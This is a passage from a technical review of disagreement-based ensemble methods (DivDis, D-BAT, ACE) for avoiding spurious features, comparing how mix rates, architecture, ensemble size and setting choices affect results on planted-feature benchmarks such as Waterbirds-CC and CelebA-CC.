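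The reason isn't clear. Unequal groups may play a part on CelebA-CC, where hair colour and gender aren't quite independent at the usual mix rate. That explanation fits Waterbirds-CC less well, because bird and background are close to independent there, as DivDis requires. The same trained ensemble would get a lower best-member score if the experimenter declared the background to be the intended feature, so high DivDis scores on these two datasets partly reflect which feature the experimenters chose. The test should routinely include scoring the ensemble with the roles reversed.

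### Diversity that doesn't carry over

Some of the wider research on ensembles reports poor results from training members together. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained to minimise the loss of their combined prediction, and found that the members inflated their apparent diversity in a way that did not generalise beyond the training data. For example, if the right output is 10, one of two members can output 12 and the other 8. The average is correct and the members look diverse, but their errors may not cancel out on a new input.

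This doesn't apply directly to DivDis, D-BAT or ACE. They score each member separately on the labelled data, so a member that outputs 12 is penalized for its error whatever the other member outputs. They measure disagreement on unlabelled inputs, so disagreeing about a labelled example doesn't improve the score.

Members can still disagree unhelpfully on the unlabelled inputs, since a large network might memorise which images to contradict the other member on. Pagliardini and colleagues observed that larger networks needed a smaller α, and thought this was because those networks could more easily find such ways to disagree. Across all their experiments, the best α ranged from 1 down to 0.000001. Memorised disagreement is easy to detect because it should largely disappear on fresh unlabelled images from the same source.

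A member that reverses the digit whenever an image looks like target data is harder to detect, because it also does so on held-out target images. On the original Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues got extremely poor results from D-BAT when they selected models by a total that included disagreement on held-out target images. They suspect that the members had learned to disagree for its own sake. Measuring held-out disagreement therefore can't replace labelling a few target images.

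Joint training can also be unstable, depending on the loss. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried to train both D-BAT members at once and found the process unstable. On a simple two-dimensional problem, it produced members with more complicated boundaries than one-at-a-time training did, and neither learned the simplest boundary. They wanted to keep the simplest boundary because the simplest feature is sometimes the intended one. DivDis also trains its heads together, as does ACE. Daniels and colleagues describe ACE as stable because each member trains towards a fixed answer of 0 or 1 on the selected inputs, rather than towards the opposite of the other member's current prediction.

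## How unlabelled data, architecture and ensemble size change the result

Lee and colleagues got 82.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds-CC with DivDis. Benoit and colleagues got 70.5% using the published code and the same kind of pre-trained network, but without data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and with a different copy of the dataset. With other networks, their accuracy fell as low as 7.8%. Differences this large make it hard to attribute a planted-feature result to the training method alone.

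### The share of conflict cases in the unlabelled data

Benoit and colleagues worked out what D-BAT and DivDis do in the quadrant task when every ensemble member has a straight decision boundary through the centre. The intended boundary is vertical and the spurious one is horizontal. The first member has already learned the spurious boundary and stays fixed while the second trains. DivDis normally trains its heads together, so for this comparison they wrote DivDis-Seq, a version that trains them one at a time.

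| Unlabelled points | Second member with D-BAT | Second member with DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two unseen quadrants (mix rate 1) | Vertical, as intended | Diagonal, a blend |
| All four quadrants equally (mix rate 0.5) | Horizontal, with the labels swapped | Vertical, as intended |

When every unlabelled point is a conflict case, D-BAT's penalty falls to zero only if the second member disagrees with the first on all of them. The vertical boundary does this, and so does the horizontal one with its labels swapped, but the swapped boundary misclassifies every training point, so the vertical boundary has the lower total loss. DivDis penalises complete disagreement as heavily as complete agreement, so it favours the diagonal, which agrees with the first member on half of the points and still fits the labels.

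When the unlabelled points cover all four quadrants, the vertical boundary agrees with the horizontal one in the familiar quadrants and disagrees in the unseen ones. The two members are therefore independent, and DivDis recovers the intended feature. D-BAT penalises every agreement, including the correct ones, and only the swapped horizontal boundary avoids them all. The proof assumes that members answer with complete certainty, so a single agreement adds −ln 0, which is infinite, to the loss, and no improvement on the labelled points can offset it.

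Between these two mix rates, the DivDis-Seq boundary tilts away from the vertical by an angle θ. With r as the mix rate,

tan θ = 2 − 1/r

Raising the mix rate from 0.75 to 1 increases the tilt from about 34 degrees to 45 degrees, and the share of conflict cases the member gets wrong rises from a third to a half.

Benoit and colleagues checked the result by training linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points. D-BAT's boundary rotated gradually as the share of familiar points in the unlabelled data grew, instead of flipping at once as the proof predicts for perfectly certain members. A small three-layer network behaved much like the linear classifiers. The ordinary version of DivDis, for which they offer no proof, also recovered both features at a mix rate of 0.5 but not at 1.

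They then repeated the comparison on digits joined to vehicles and digits joined to clothing. D-BAT did best when every unlabelled picture was a conflict case, and DivDis did best when half of them were. At other proportions, accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points. As the share of conflict cases (the mix rate) approached zero, every method fell to about 50%, because the unlabelled pictures no longer contained anything to separate the features.

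The two methods still had different best mix rates when Benoit and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each mix rate, using labelled, balanced data that a practitioner would not have. But D-BAT can succeed at a mix rate of 0.5, as it did on Pagliardini and colleagues' images of digits joined to clothing. The proof applies to a penalty strong enough to override the labels, and a weaker one can leave predictions on the familiar pairs unchanged.

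The effect was also much smaller on photographs of faces. The table gives average accuracy on CelebA-CC, with hair colour as the intended feature.

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at its predicted mix rate, but using the other method's best rate lowered its score by less than two points. Having some conflict cases mattered far more than having the ideal share of them. These results are averages and could hide larger changes in a small group such as blond men.

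### When the correct members have the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues state the same problem more generally. They ask whether a correct pair of members, one for each feature, minimises a disagreement loss. If it doesn't, successful optimisation leads away from that pair.

With D-BAT, a correct pair reaches the minimum loss only at a mix rate of 1, because D-BAT penalises the pair for agreeing on any familiar input.

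DivDis reaches its minimum when the members' answers are independent. Suppose the intended feature has the value 1 on a share a of the target inputs, and the spurious feature on a share b. If the features are independent, they conflict on a share

r* = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

of the inputs, so a correct pair reaches the minimum only when the actual mix rate equals r*. With balanced features, a and b are both 0.5, and r* is 0.5 too. The photographic and text datasets have unequal groups, which moves the required value. Daniels and colleagues calculated it for each mix rate they tested:

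| Actual mix rate | Rate required on CelebA-CC | Rate required on MultiNLI-CC-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

On CelebA-CC, then, DivDis's assumption holds at a mix rate of 0.75 rather than 0.5. It nearly holds at 1 as well, but only because one conflict group makes up 98% of the target data, so neither feature varies enough to carry much information about the other. The loss gives little guidance at that mix rate, because a head that gave the same answer to every target image would also have almost no mutual information with the other head.

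With ACE, the result depends on the minimum share the designer assumed for each kind of conflict case. If the true shares are at least that large, a correct pair ranks real conflict cases first, so all the selected disagreements are right and the loss is zero. If the assumed minimum is too high, the method runs out of real conflict cases and has to select some familiar inputs. A correct pair agrees on those inputs and is penalised for it.

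Giving a correct pair the lowest loss doesn't guarantee success. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training already does this, because a correct pair fits the labels perfectly, but so does a pair that has learned the same shortcut twice. A useful loss must also be higher for incorrect pairs.

### ACE at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues ran their six-dataset comparison at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and averaged accuracy over both features. They set ACE's assumed minimum to 0.1 in some runs and 0.5 in others.

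ACE 0.1 did better than every other method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its results worsened as conflict cases became more common. Its assumption held throughout, so the proof can't explain the decline. A more likely reason is that it used too little of the data. It selects only six or seven images from a batch of 64 unlabelled ones. If all 64 are conflict cases, the loss doesn't cover the other 57 or so, and the members can keep agreeing on them.

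ACE 0.5 performed best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. It selects 32 images from each batch of 64, but at a mix rate of 0.1 only about six of the 64 are conflict cases. Even if it ranked the images perfectly, it would therefore train the members to disagree about some 26 familiar images. Raising the assumed minimum mix rate gradually during training, as ACE normally does, substantially reduced the damage.

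The overestimate did less harm to performance on the worst group for the intended feature, where ACE 0.5 roughly matched or beat the other methods across the mix rates on Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the text dataset. A designer who cares only about the intended feature might therefore accept a higher assumed minimum than one who wants a clean member for each feature.

Even a correct minimum can be too high for an individual batch. The proof applies to a whole dataset, but training uses batches of 64 images. With a balanced mix rate of 0.5, a batch contains 16 conflict cases of each kind on average, and ACE 0.5 selects 16 of each. In nearly half of the batches, a given kind has fewer than 16. A slightly lower minimum or a larger batch would leave some room for this variation.

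If ACE 0.1 divides its minimum evenly between the two kinds of conflict case, it assumes that each makes up at least 5% of the data. On CelebA-CC at the usual mix rate, the smaller kind makes up 1%, so the assumption is wrong even though conflict cases as a whole are common enough. Daniels and colleagues found that pooling the two kinds worked better on datasets with unequal groups, and selecting them separately worked better on balanced data. The choice had a large effect on accuracy, so it belongs in any description of the experiment.

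### Architecture and pre-training

A network's architecture and pre-training influence which features it learns easily. Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of the two on Waterbirds-CC, using two-member ensembles throughout. The architectures were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Some networks started from random weights. Others were pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, either with its labels or by a self-supervised method such as MoCo-v2, MAE or DINO, which needs no labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy for seven of the ten combinations.

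| Network and pre-training | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second member | DivDis, better head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ViT-B/16, none | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

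Both methods did best with the ResNet-50 pre-trained with ImageNet labels. The next-best network was about 10 points worse for D-BAT and 21 points worse for DivDis. Without pre-training, neither method produced a usable bird classifier. Four or five thousand photographs are probably too few to learn what birds look like from scratch, and disagreement can't supply a feature the network can't represent.

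The best network on one dataset was not the best on another. Benoit and colleagues also used Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of household and office objects in several visual styles. They trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. The ViT-B/16 pretrained with ImageNet labels did best, at 79.2% with D-BAT and 70.7% with DivDis, and the next-best networks were 17 and 15 points behind. The same network reached only 22.7% with DivDis on Waterbirds-CC. ImageNet accuracy did not predict which network would do best, since the MAE network was the most accurate on ImageNet but came first on neither of the other datasets.

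Some of these gaps may come from the training settings rather than the networks. Every network used the same optimiser and learning rate, although vision transformers often need different settings from convolutional networks. The search also covered only two penalty strengths for D-BAT and three for DivDis. The experiment gives good evidence that the choice of network matters under a fixed training setup, but it doesn't show how well each network could do with careful tuning.

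Benoit and colleagues also looked at what the members learn when they miss the intended feature. They trained two new networks on a member's answers and measured how often the two agreed on new images. On a version of CIFAR-10 with a spurious labelling, the original D-BAT and DivDis members had accuracies of only 60.1% and 57.3%. Yet the networks trained on their answers agreed 82% of the time for D-BAT and 81% for DivDis, close to the 83% for networks trained on the intended labels and well above the 63% for random answers.

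Disagreement training had therefore produced functions that other networks of the same kind could learn reliably, but most of them were the wrong ones. This plausibly explains why architecture matters so much. The penalty rules out the function that the first member already uses, so the second member learns whichever remaining function is easiest for the network to learn. If the intended feature isn't among the easiest to learn, two members won't find it.

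### Reversing the ranking of two architectures

The effects of architecture and unlabelled data can't be measured separately and then added together. Benoit and colleagues showed this with D-BAT on CIFAR-10, using a plain fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and a small convolutional one (ResNet18). The intended task was to separate five classes, such as airplanes and cats, from the other five.

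They started from two spurious labellings that other researchers had found by automated search. An MLP learns one more readily than the intended classes, and a ResNet18 learns the other more readily. The training set contained only the roughly 12,000 images on which both spurious labellings matched the intended one. They built two different unlabelled sets of about 24,000 images each from the remaining images. The table gives the accuracy of a two-member D-BAT ensemble on new images of the same kind as the unlabelled set.

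| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's shortcut is always wrong, and ResNet18's is wrong half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's shortcut is always wrong, and the MLP's is wrong half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Changing only the unlabelled images reversed the ranking. The quadrant task shows why, since a member that contradicts the first everywhere gives the intended labels if the first is always wrong, but does no better than guessing if the first is wrong half the time.

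The same pictures therefore had a mix rate of 1 for one network's shortcut and 0.5 for the other's. In a normal planted-feature test, the experimenter calculates the mix rate from the planted feature, but D-BAT responds to whatever the first member learned. The two mix rates match only if the first member follows the planted feature closely. The experimenter can check this by measuring how often the first member's answers differ from the intended labels on the target data.

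A vision transformer and ResNet18 showed a milder reversal. The transformer led by 76.4% to 58.1% on images where its shortcut was always wrong, and ResNet18 led by 79.0% to 68.1% on images where its own shortcut was always wrong. In the MLP experiment, the accuracies changed roughly linearly as Benoit and colleagues moved in small steps from one kind of unlabelled data to the other. They had built the data to exploit each network's preferences and adjusted the spurious labellings to strengthen those preferences, so reversals this large may be rare in data that nobody designed. They expect DivDis to be sensitive in the same way but did not test this.

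They suggest giving the members different architectures and pre-training. Jain and colleagues' edge-based networks are a version of this idea in which the members are trained independently. For D-BAT, the choice of the first network would matter most, because every later member trains against it.

### More members

Benoit and colleagues tested whether adding ensemble members can compensate for a poor choice of network. They used Waterbirds-CC and the second-best network for each method, which left plenty of room for improvement. The table gives the best member's worst-group accuracy over three seeds.

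| Members | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.1% ± 3.7 | 49.4% ± 10.3 |
| 3 | 57.1% ± 3.7 | 51.7% ± 6.0 |
| 4 | 57.1% ± 3.7 | 49.6% ± 8.3 |
| 5 | 57.1% ± 3.7 | 48.4% ± 0.9 |

D-BAT's score is constant because its second member remained the best, while the third, fourth and fifth scored 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%. Adding members can't lower D-BAT's best score because earlier members stay fixed. Each DivDis row is a new ensemble, and the rows differ by well within the variation between seeds. On Office-Home, going from two to five members raised D-BAT's score from 61.9% to 62.6% and lowered DivDis's from 55.9% to 53.1%.

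With two possible labels, a third D-BAT member must agree with one of the first two wherever they disagree, which limits how much it can differ from both. DivDis has a related difficulty when only two features predict the label. Four rules fit the joined digits and vehicles, but when all four combinations of digit and vehicle are equally common, the digit and vehicle rules are the only independent pair. A third head must therefore incur some penalty, fit the training labels less well, or use a feature that nobody planted.

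Extra heads should be more useful when there are more features to find, as in the collages of four small pictures. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two heads and with four on these collages. Two heads can specialise in at most two of the four pictures. The table gives the best head's accuracy on each picture.

| Heads | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
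| 2 | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

The improvement was clearest for the house number. Lee and colleagues conclude that the number of heads should match the number of features. An experimenter who planted four features can follow that advice, but a practitioner would have to guess how many features there are.

Benoit and colleagues trained up to 64 DivDis heads on Waterbirds-CC and found that the best head got worse as the number of heads grew, even though picking the best of more heads would tend to raise the top score by chance. They tentatively suggest that training no longer reduces the disagreement loss properly beyond about eight heads, because the loss is an average over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so one pair of identical heads barely affects the average.

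Their formula also weakens the disagreement penalty on each head as heads are added, because it sums the label losses of all K heads but averages the penalty over pairs. Relative to its label loss, the penalty on one head is proportional to 2/K, so at 64 heads it is 1/32 of its strength at two. Part of the decline may therefore come from a penalty setting that suited two heads but not 64, and a fair test would raise the penalty along with the number of heads. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalising the most similar pair instead of the average. They did not train 64 D-BAT members because that would have taken too much compute.

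ACE has a different scaling problem. Daniels and colleagues define a group for every combination of answers in which at least two members disagree. An ensemble of F members has 2ᶠ − 2 such groups, which is 2 for two members, 30 for five and 62 for six. If a minimum of 0.5 is divided evenly among 62 groups, each group's share of a 64-image batch is about half an image. The method rounds down, so it would select no images. Pooling the groups avoids this, but Daniels and colleagues' experiments all used two members.

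### Exceptions in the training data

Real correlations often have exceptions, and even a few can change the task. In the original Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background gets about 5% of the training images wrong, so the labels match the bird slightly better than the background. Daniels and colleagues ran the three methods on this version, and also gave one ensemble member background labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the bird.

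| Method | Bird labels for both members | Background labels for one member |
|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 75.6% ± 7.0 |
| DivDis | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 66.9% ± 3.2 |
| ACE 0.1 | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 54.3% ± 8.8 |
| Ordinary training | 51.1% ± 10.2 | not applicable |
| D-BAT | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 50.3% ± 5.4 |

ACE 0.5 and DivDis both did much better than ordinary training, but the spread is too large to tell which of the two was better. ACE 0.1 barely improved on ordinary training, which fits its weak results elsewhere when conflict cases were much more common than it was configured for. D-BAT did worse than ordinary training, and its spread of 23.4 points suggests that results varied widely between runs.

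Labelled exceptions to the correlation make the intended feature easier to find but the spurious one harder. A member that predicts from the background misclassifies 240 labelled birds, and the label loss penalises those errors. Giving one head background labels raised DivDis's accuracy on the background from 72.9% to 92.4%. Scoring both features on data with exceptions is therefore a slightly different test from measuring coverage under complete correlation, where a member can use either feature without misclassifying any labelled example.

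When exceptions are available, an ensemble also has to compete with methods that learn from them directly. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with published results for the reweighting method Just Train Twice. When each method's settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy on labelled target data, Just Train Twice scored 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 85.6% and 55.0% for DivDis. When the settings were chosen by average accuracy, DivDis scored 81.0% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on CelebA, compared with 62.5% and 40.6% for Just Train Twice. DivDis depended less on knowing the groups, but Just Train Twice did better when that knowledge was available.

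Even a few exceptions can matter, so an experimenter who intends a complete correlation should count them after building the dataset. A mistake in the labels or in the pairing of images could introduce a few dozen.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Every disagreement method has a penalty strength, and most have several other settings. Lee and colleagues argue for choosing these settings by held-out accuracy on the training distribution, but their argument depends on the data containing exceptions to the spurious correlation. When 5% of held-out Waterbirds images are exceptions, a perfect background classifier scores 95% and a perfect bird classifier scores 100%, so accuracy distinguishes them. Both score 100% if the correlation is complete, and held-out accuracy can then reveal a penalty so strong that the members no longer fit the labels, but not one too weak to separate the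 features.

Daniels and colleagues compared the held-out training loss with their own criterion, the sum of the training and disagreement losses on held-out data. They used five datasets and a range of mix rates.

| Method | Choosing by held-out training loss | Choosing by the total |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Misleading: lower loss went with lower target accuracy | Almost perfect guide |
| DivDis | About as good as choosing at random | Good only near its preferred mix rate |
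| D-BAT | Good guide | Good only near its preferred mix rate |

The result for ACE makes sense because two members that have both learned the shortcut can still have a very low training loss. For D-BAT, an excessive penalty makes members contradict correct answers on familiar inputs, and this can show up on the labelled data. DivDis is harder to deal with because Lee and colleagues' procedure has no clear support under complete correlation, and Daniels and colleagues' requires some knowledge of the mix rate.

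Daniels and colleagues weight both losses equally in the total they use to compare settings, although they trained with other weights, from 1 to 8 for ACE, 1 to 64 for DivDis and 0.01 to 0.3 for D-BAT. They tuned these weights only at each dataset's usual mix rate and reused them at the other rates, so some of the decline at unusual mix rates could come from poorly tuned weights.

ACE's assumed minimum has to be chosen differently, because a very low minimum is always easy to satisfy. Daniels and colleagues train with a range of values and look for where the held-out loss starts to rise. Below the true mix rate, the selected inputs can all be real conflict cases and the loss should stay low, but above it the method has to include familiar inputs. The designer chooses the highest value before the rise. The rise was very clear on joined pictures and moderately clear on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.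 The exact cut-off is less reliable, since the researchers picked it after seeing the true mix rates and the test results. The search also takes many training runs.

A few target labels could help to choose the settings more directly. DivDis already uses 16 to choose between its heads, and the same 16 could serve both purposes, as long as the final score is computed on labels not used for either choice.

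### What to vary before claiming coverage

A convincing test needs several values of each setting. These would be reasonable choices for two planted features:

| Setting | Values to try | Details to report |
|---|---|---|
| Mix rate | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | The share of each conflict group, and any minimum the method assumes |
| Network | A convolutional network and a transformer, plus one without pre-training | How often an ordinary version of each is wrong on the target data |
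| Number of members | 2, 4 and 8 | Every member's score, and whether the penalty changed with the number |
| Exceptions | None, then about 5% | The exact number in the training set |
| Choice of settings | Without target labels, then with them | Both scores, and the number of settings tried |

Leaving aside exceptions and the choice of settings, a full grid of five mix rates, three networks and three ensemble sizes, with three seeds each, would take 135 ensembles. Changing one setting at a time from a common starting point would take only 27, but it could miss a reversal like the one between the MLP and ResNet18. A compromise is to try every network at every mix rate and vary ensemble size separately, which takes 51.

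The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on using target labels to choose settings, which practitioners particularly need to know. If settings chosen with target labels give 90% and settings chosen without them give 60%, the method can produce a member that follows the intended feature, but someone without those labels would not have known which settings to use.

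## Why success with one planted feature may not carry over to many unknown ones

Even if a team trains two members on Waterbirds-CC and one of them classifies by the bird, the same method may not protect an X-ray classifier from shortcuts that nobody has noticed. The X-ray data may contain far more features than the ensemble has members, and nobody has chosen unlabelled images that separate the right features. The members may also find an easier way to disagree than by learning to recognise the disease. An ensemble could cope with one of these difficulties and still fail because of another.

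### More features than members

If there are only two features and training makes two members use different ones, one member must use the intended feature. With 100 features, two members that each use one leave at least 98 unused, and the intended feature may be among them.

For a rough calculation, suppose each member uses exactly one feature and is equally likely to use any of them. The table gives the chance that at least one member uses the intended feature, first for independent members and then for members that training has forced to differ.

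| Features | Two independent members | Two different members | Ten independent members | Ten different members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 44% | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 65% | 100% |
| 100 | 2% | 2% | 9.6% | 10% |

With 100 features and ten members, the chance that at least one member finds the intended feature is about 10%, whether or not the members are trained to disagree. Disagreement training raises the chance from 75% to 100% when two members face two features, but here it adds less than half a percentage point. It helps more when the ensemble is large enough to cover most of the features. Reaching a 95% chance takes 95 members that all use different features, or 299 independent ones.

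Simplicity bias is a good reason to doubt the assumption that an ensemble is equally likely to find each feature. Pagliardini and colleagues expect D-BAT to search among the few simplest functions that fit the data. If so, whether it finds the intended feature depends on how many other features are easier to learn. Three members might be enough if the intended feature is the third easiest of 100, but ten would always miss it if it were the thirtieth. In a typical planted-feature test, it is the second easiest, because the experimenter has added only one easier feature.

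Members can also combine features, so there are many more functions than features. With F two-valued features that always agree in training, the labels settle only two of the 2ᶠ possible combinations. The number of functions that fit is therefore

2^(2ᶠ − 2)

which is 4 for two features, 16,384 for four and about a billion for five. Most of these functions are complicated mixtures that a network may never learn, but an ensemble that covers all four functions in the two-feature test has covered a very small set.

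### Four features in one collage

Teney and colleagues' collages are an intermediate case between one planted shortcut and many unknown ones. Each collage joins four small grey pictures in a square: a handwritten zero or one, a house number zero or one, a pullover or coat, and a car or truck. In the 51,200 training collages, all four pictures indicate the same label. Each of the four test sets has 10,240 collages, with labels that follow a different picture, so any of the four pictures can serve as the intended feature.

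The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 16 units each. The table shows the best network's accuracy on each picture, averaged over five runs. Each picture's upper bound comes from networks trained with only that picture predictive.

| Ensemble | Digit | House number | Clothing | Car or truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 independent networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
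| 8 with the gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

The independent networks learned only the digit. Their 51.2% on clothing is about what luck would produce, since the best of 32 guessing networks would score roughly 51% on a test set of this size. All 160 networks in the five runs missed the other three pictures, so the chance that a single network finds one of them is probably below 2%. Several standard training penalties did no better, and dropout, which hides random parts of the input during training, raised the best scores on those pictures only to 53–55%.

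With the gradient penalty, every 32-network ensemble included networks that used each of the four pictures. This is good evidence that diversity training can work with more than two features, but it recovered some features better than others. With 96 networks, the best network closed 87% of the gap between guessing and the upper bound for the house number, 79% for clothing and 63% for the car or truck. Going from 8 networks to 96 mostly helped with clothing and vehicles, which suggests that harder features need larger ensembles.

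More of the networks relied on the digit and the clothing than on the other two pictures, so networks were not equally likely to rely on each feature here either. The ensemble had 32 networks, eight for each of the four planted features. At the same ratio, 100 features would need 800 networks, and the penalty would cover 319,600 pairs of networks instead of 496. The collage results do not show that the method would still work at that size.

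The networks also separated the features less cleanly than the best scores suggest. Teney and colleagues report the accuracy of the best networks from ensembles of 32 on all four test sets. The best network for house numbers scored 79.3% on them and between 51% and 52% on the other pictures. The best network for vehicles scored 59.6% on vehicles but also 56.1% on clothing, so in at least some runs it had probably learned a mixture of the two.

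Other tests with several planted features are less encouraging. DivDis with four heads learned very little about the vehicles in the same collages. In Scimeca and colleagues' ensembles of 100, at least 77 members still followed the main cue. Daniels and colleagues define ACE for any number of concepts, but all their tests with complete correlation use two.

Collages are also much simpler than most real data. The four features sit in separate quarters, which suits a penalty that compares networks pixel by pixel. Teney and colleagues offer a harder version in which the pictures change places from one collage to the next, but used the fixed version for these experiments. In a photograph of a bird, the plumage, outline and size share the same pixels, and the number of features to look for is unknown.

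### What the experimenter supplies

In a planted-feature test, the experimenter knows which feature is spurious and makes sure the unlabelled data separates it from the intended one. An unknown shortcut may stay correlated with the intended feature in the unlabelled data too.

The camera in the earlier example is a shortcut of this kind. If one camera took every cow photograph and another took every camel photograph, unlabelled images of cows in deserts would separate the animal from the background, but not from the camera. One member might learn the background and the other the camera, and they would disagree about every cow in the desert. The member that learned the camera would be right each time, so a few labels would identify it as the better one. It would then fail on cows photographed with a different camera.

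No disagreement loss can prevent this, because every such loss depends only on the members' answers to the unlabelled inputs. If the animal and the camera indicate the same label on every one of those inputs, replacing one rule with the other leaves the loss unchanged. For the same reason, every method in Benoit and colleagues' experiments on joined pictures fell to about 50% as the share of conflict cases in the unlabelled data approached zero. They could anticipate the problem because they had set that share themselves.

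The more shortcuts there are, the more likely it is that at least one stays correlated with the intended feature in the unlabelled data. If there are 20, and each independently has a 90% chance of separating from the intended feature, the chance that all 20 do so is 12%. A shortcut that stays correlated matters only if a member of the ensemble learns it, but simplicity bias makes that likely for shortcuts that are easy to learn.

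Pagliardini and colleagues' theorem about colour and shape also depends on unlabelled inputs with new combinations of features. They illustrate this with a network that recognises a crowned crane by its crest. To make a second network use another feature, such as the beak or the red throat pouch, they show both networks a picture of a porcupine, which has spines that look like the crest but no beak or throat pouch. Someone who doesn't know that the first network relies on the crest has no reason to include a porcupine.

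Less suitable unlabelled data can remove much of the benefit. When Pagliardini and colleagues used frogs and other unfamiliar categories as the unlabelled data, the better D-BAT member's accuracy on digits joined to vehicles fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. An ordinary network scored 50.0%. Accuracy fell less on digits joined to clothing, from 94.8% to 89.0%, and stayed at about 90% on coloured digits, although the coloured-digit test with unfamiliar categories used only five of the ten digits for training and testing. D-BAT can work without examples from the test categories, but the loss was greatest for the hardest of the three intended features.

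Researchers can also use knowledge of the shortcut when they choose settings. Teney and colleagues tried their gradient penalty on photographs of people doing six activities, where the usual training scene (climbing on rock, for example) differs from the test scene (climbing on ice). The accuracy of the best of 64 networks rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. But they used the test photographs to choose the strength of the penalty, and report that they found no reliable way to choose it without them. Someone who hasn't identified the shortcut would not have such photographs.

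A blind test would reduce this advantage. A second person would plant several features, choose the unlabelled data and keep the list of features secret until the person training the networks had fixed the number of members and all the settings. The four collage test sets could serve for this if the person training the networks saw only one of them beforehand. The test would show how much the ensemble's success depends on knowing the features. The second person could also leave one planted feature correlated with the intended feature in the unlabelled data, to see how this affects the result.

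### Disagreement about something irrelevant

Members can disagree without either of them using the intended feature. With 100 unrelated features, two members could use any of 4,950 pairs, and only 99 of those include the intended feature. If each feature takes its two values equally often, the two features in every pair are statistically independent, so DivDis does not favor the 99. In the two-feature test, there is only one pair, and it includes the intended feature.

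What people regard as one feature may also be many features to a network. Before choosing their final method, Teney and colleagues trained networks on the collages one after another, penalising each new network for resembling earlier ones. The networks did differ, but only because each relied on a different pixel of the handwritten digit. None relied on another picture in the collage, even when the researchers trained a very large number of networks. Training all the networks at once worked much better, for reasons that Teney and colleagues explain only informally. They also say that nothing guarantees the members will separate features in a way that makes sense to people.

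A second member can also copy the first on training pictures and reverse its answers on pictures that look unlabelled, which satisfies both D-BAT and ACE. Pagliardini and colleagues expect this failure when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning another feature. DivDis penalises complete disagreement, but reversing only half of the answers can avoid the penalty. Suppose the unlabelled pictures are slightly darker than the training pictures, and the second member reverses the first one's answers only on the darkest half of the unlabelled pictures. If darkness is unrelated to the digit, the two members' answers are independent and contain the usual proportions of each label, so DivDis's penalties are also at their minimum.

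Networks can more easily find solutions that rely on telling training data from unlabelled data in real applications than in most planted-feature tests. In a joined-picture test, the training and unlabelled pictures come from the same collections of digits and vehicles, so they differ in little besides the new combinations. A hospital's unlabelled X-rays might come from a different scanner, which a network might recognise from the overall brightness. A method can therefore pass the planted test without showing that it avoids such solutions when they are easier to find.

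Daniels and colleagues count disagreement about unrelated features as one of two fundamental limitations of ACE. They suggest borrowing a technique from domain adaptation, which adapts a model trained on one kind of data to another. Training would penalise differences between the network's internal representations of labelled and unlabelled inputs, so that the members couldn't easily distinguish the two sets.

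Penalizing differences between the labelled and unlabelled data could remove the scanner's influence, but some of those differences are legitimate. Conflict cases occur only in the unlabelled data, and a penalty strong enough to make the two sets look identical could hide the new combinations that disagreement training needs. Pagliardini and colleagues give a related warning about methods that make different kinds of data indistinguishable. A network that labels pictures of a crane and a porcupine both as "crane" treats them alike but is wrong about the porcupine.

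### Diverse members that are all wrong

The earlier example of seven members that disagree widely without doing better than chance is an instance of Benoit and colleagues' Proposition 2. Suppose there are n unlabelled inputs with two possible labels, and the network can represent every way of labelling them. According to the proposition, an ensemble can then have 2n − 1 members, where any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none labels more than half correctly. All of them can fit the training data perfectly, because the training labels don't constrain how the network labels the new inputs.

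With four inputs, the formula gives seven members. If the true labels are 1111, the seven could be:

0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001, 0110

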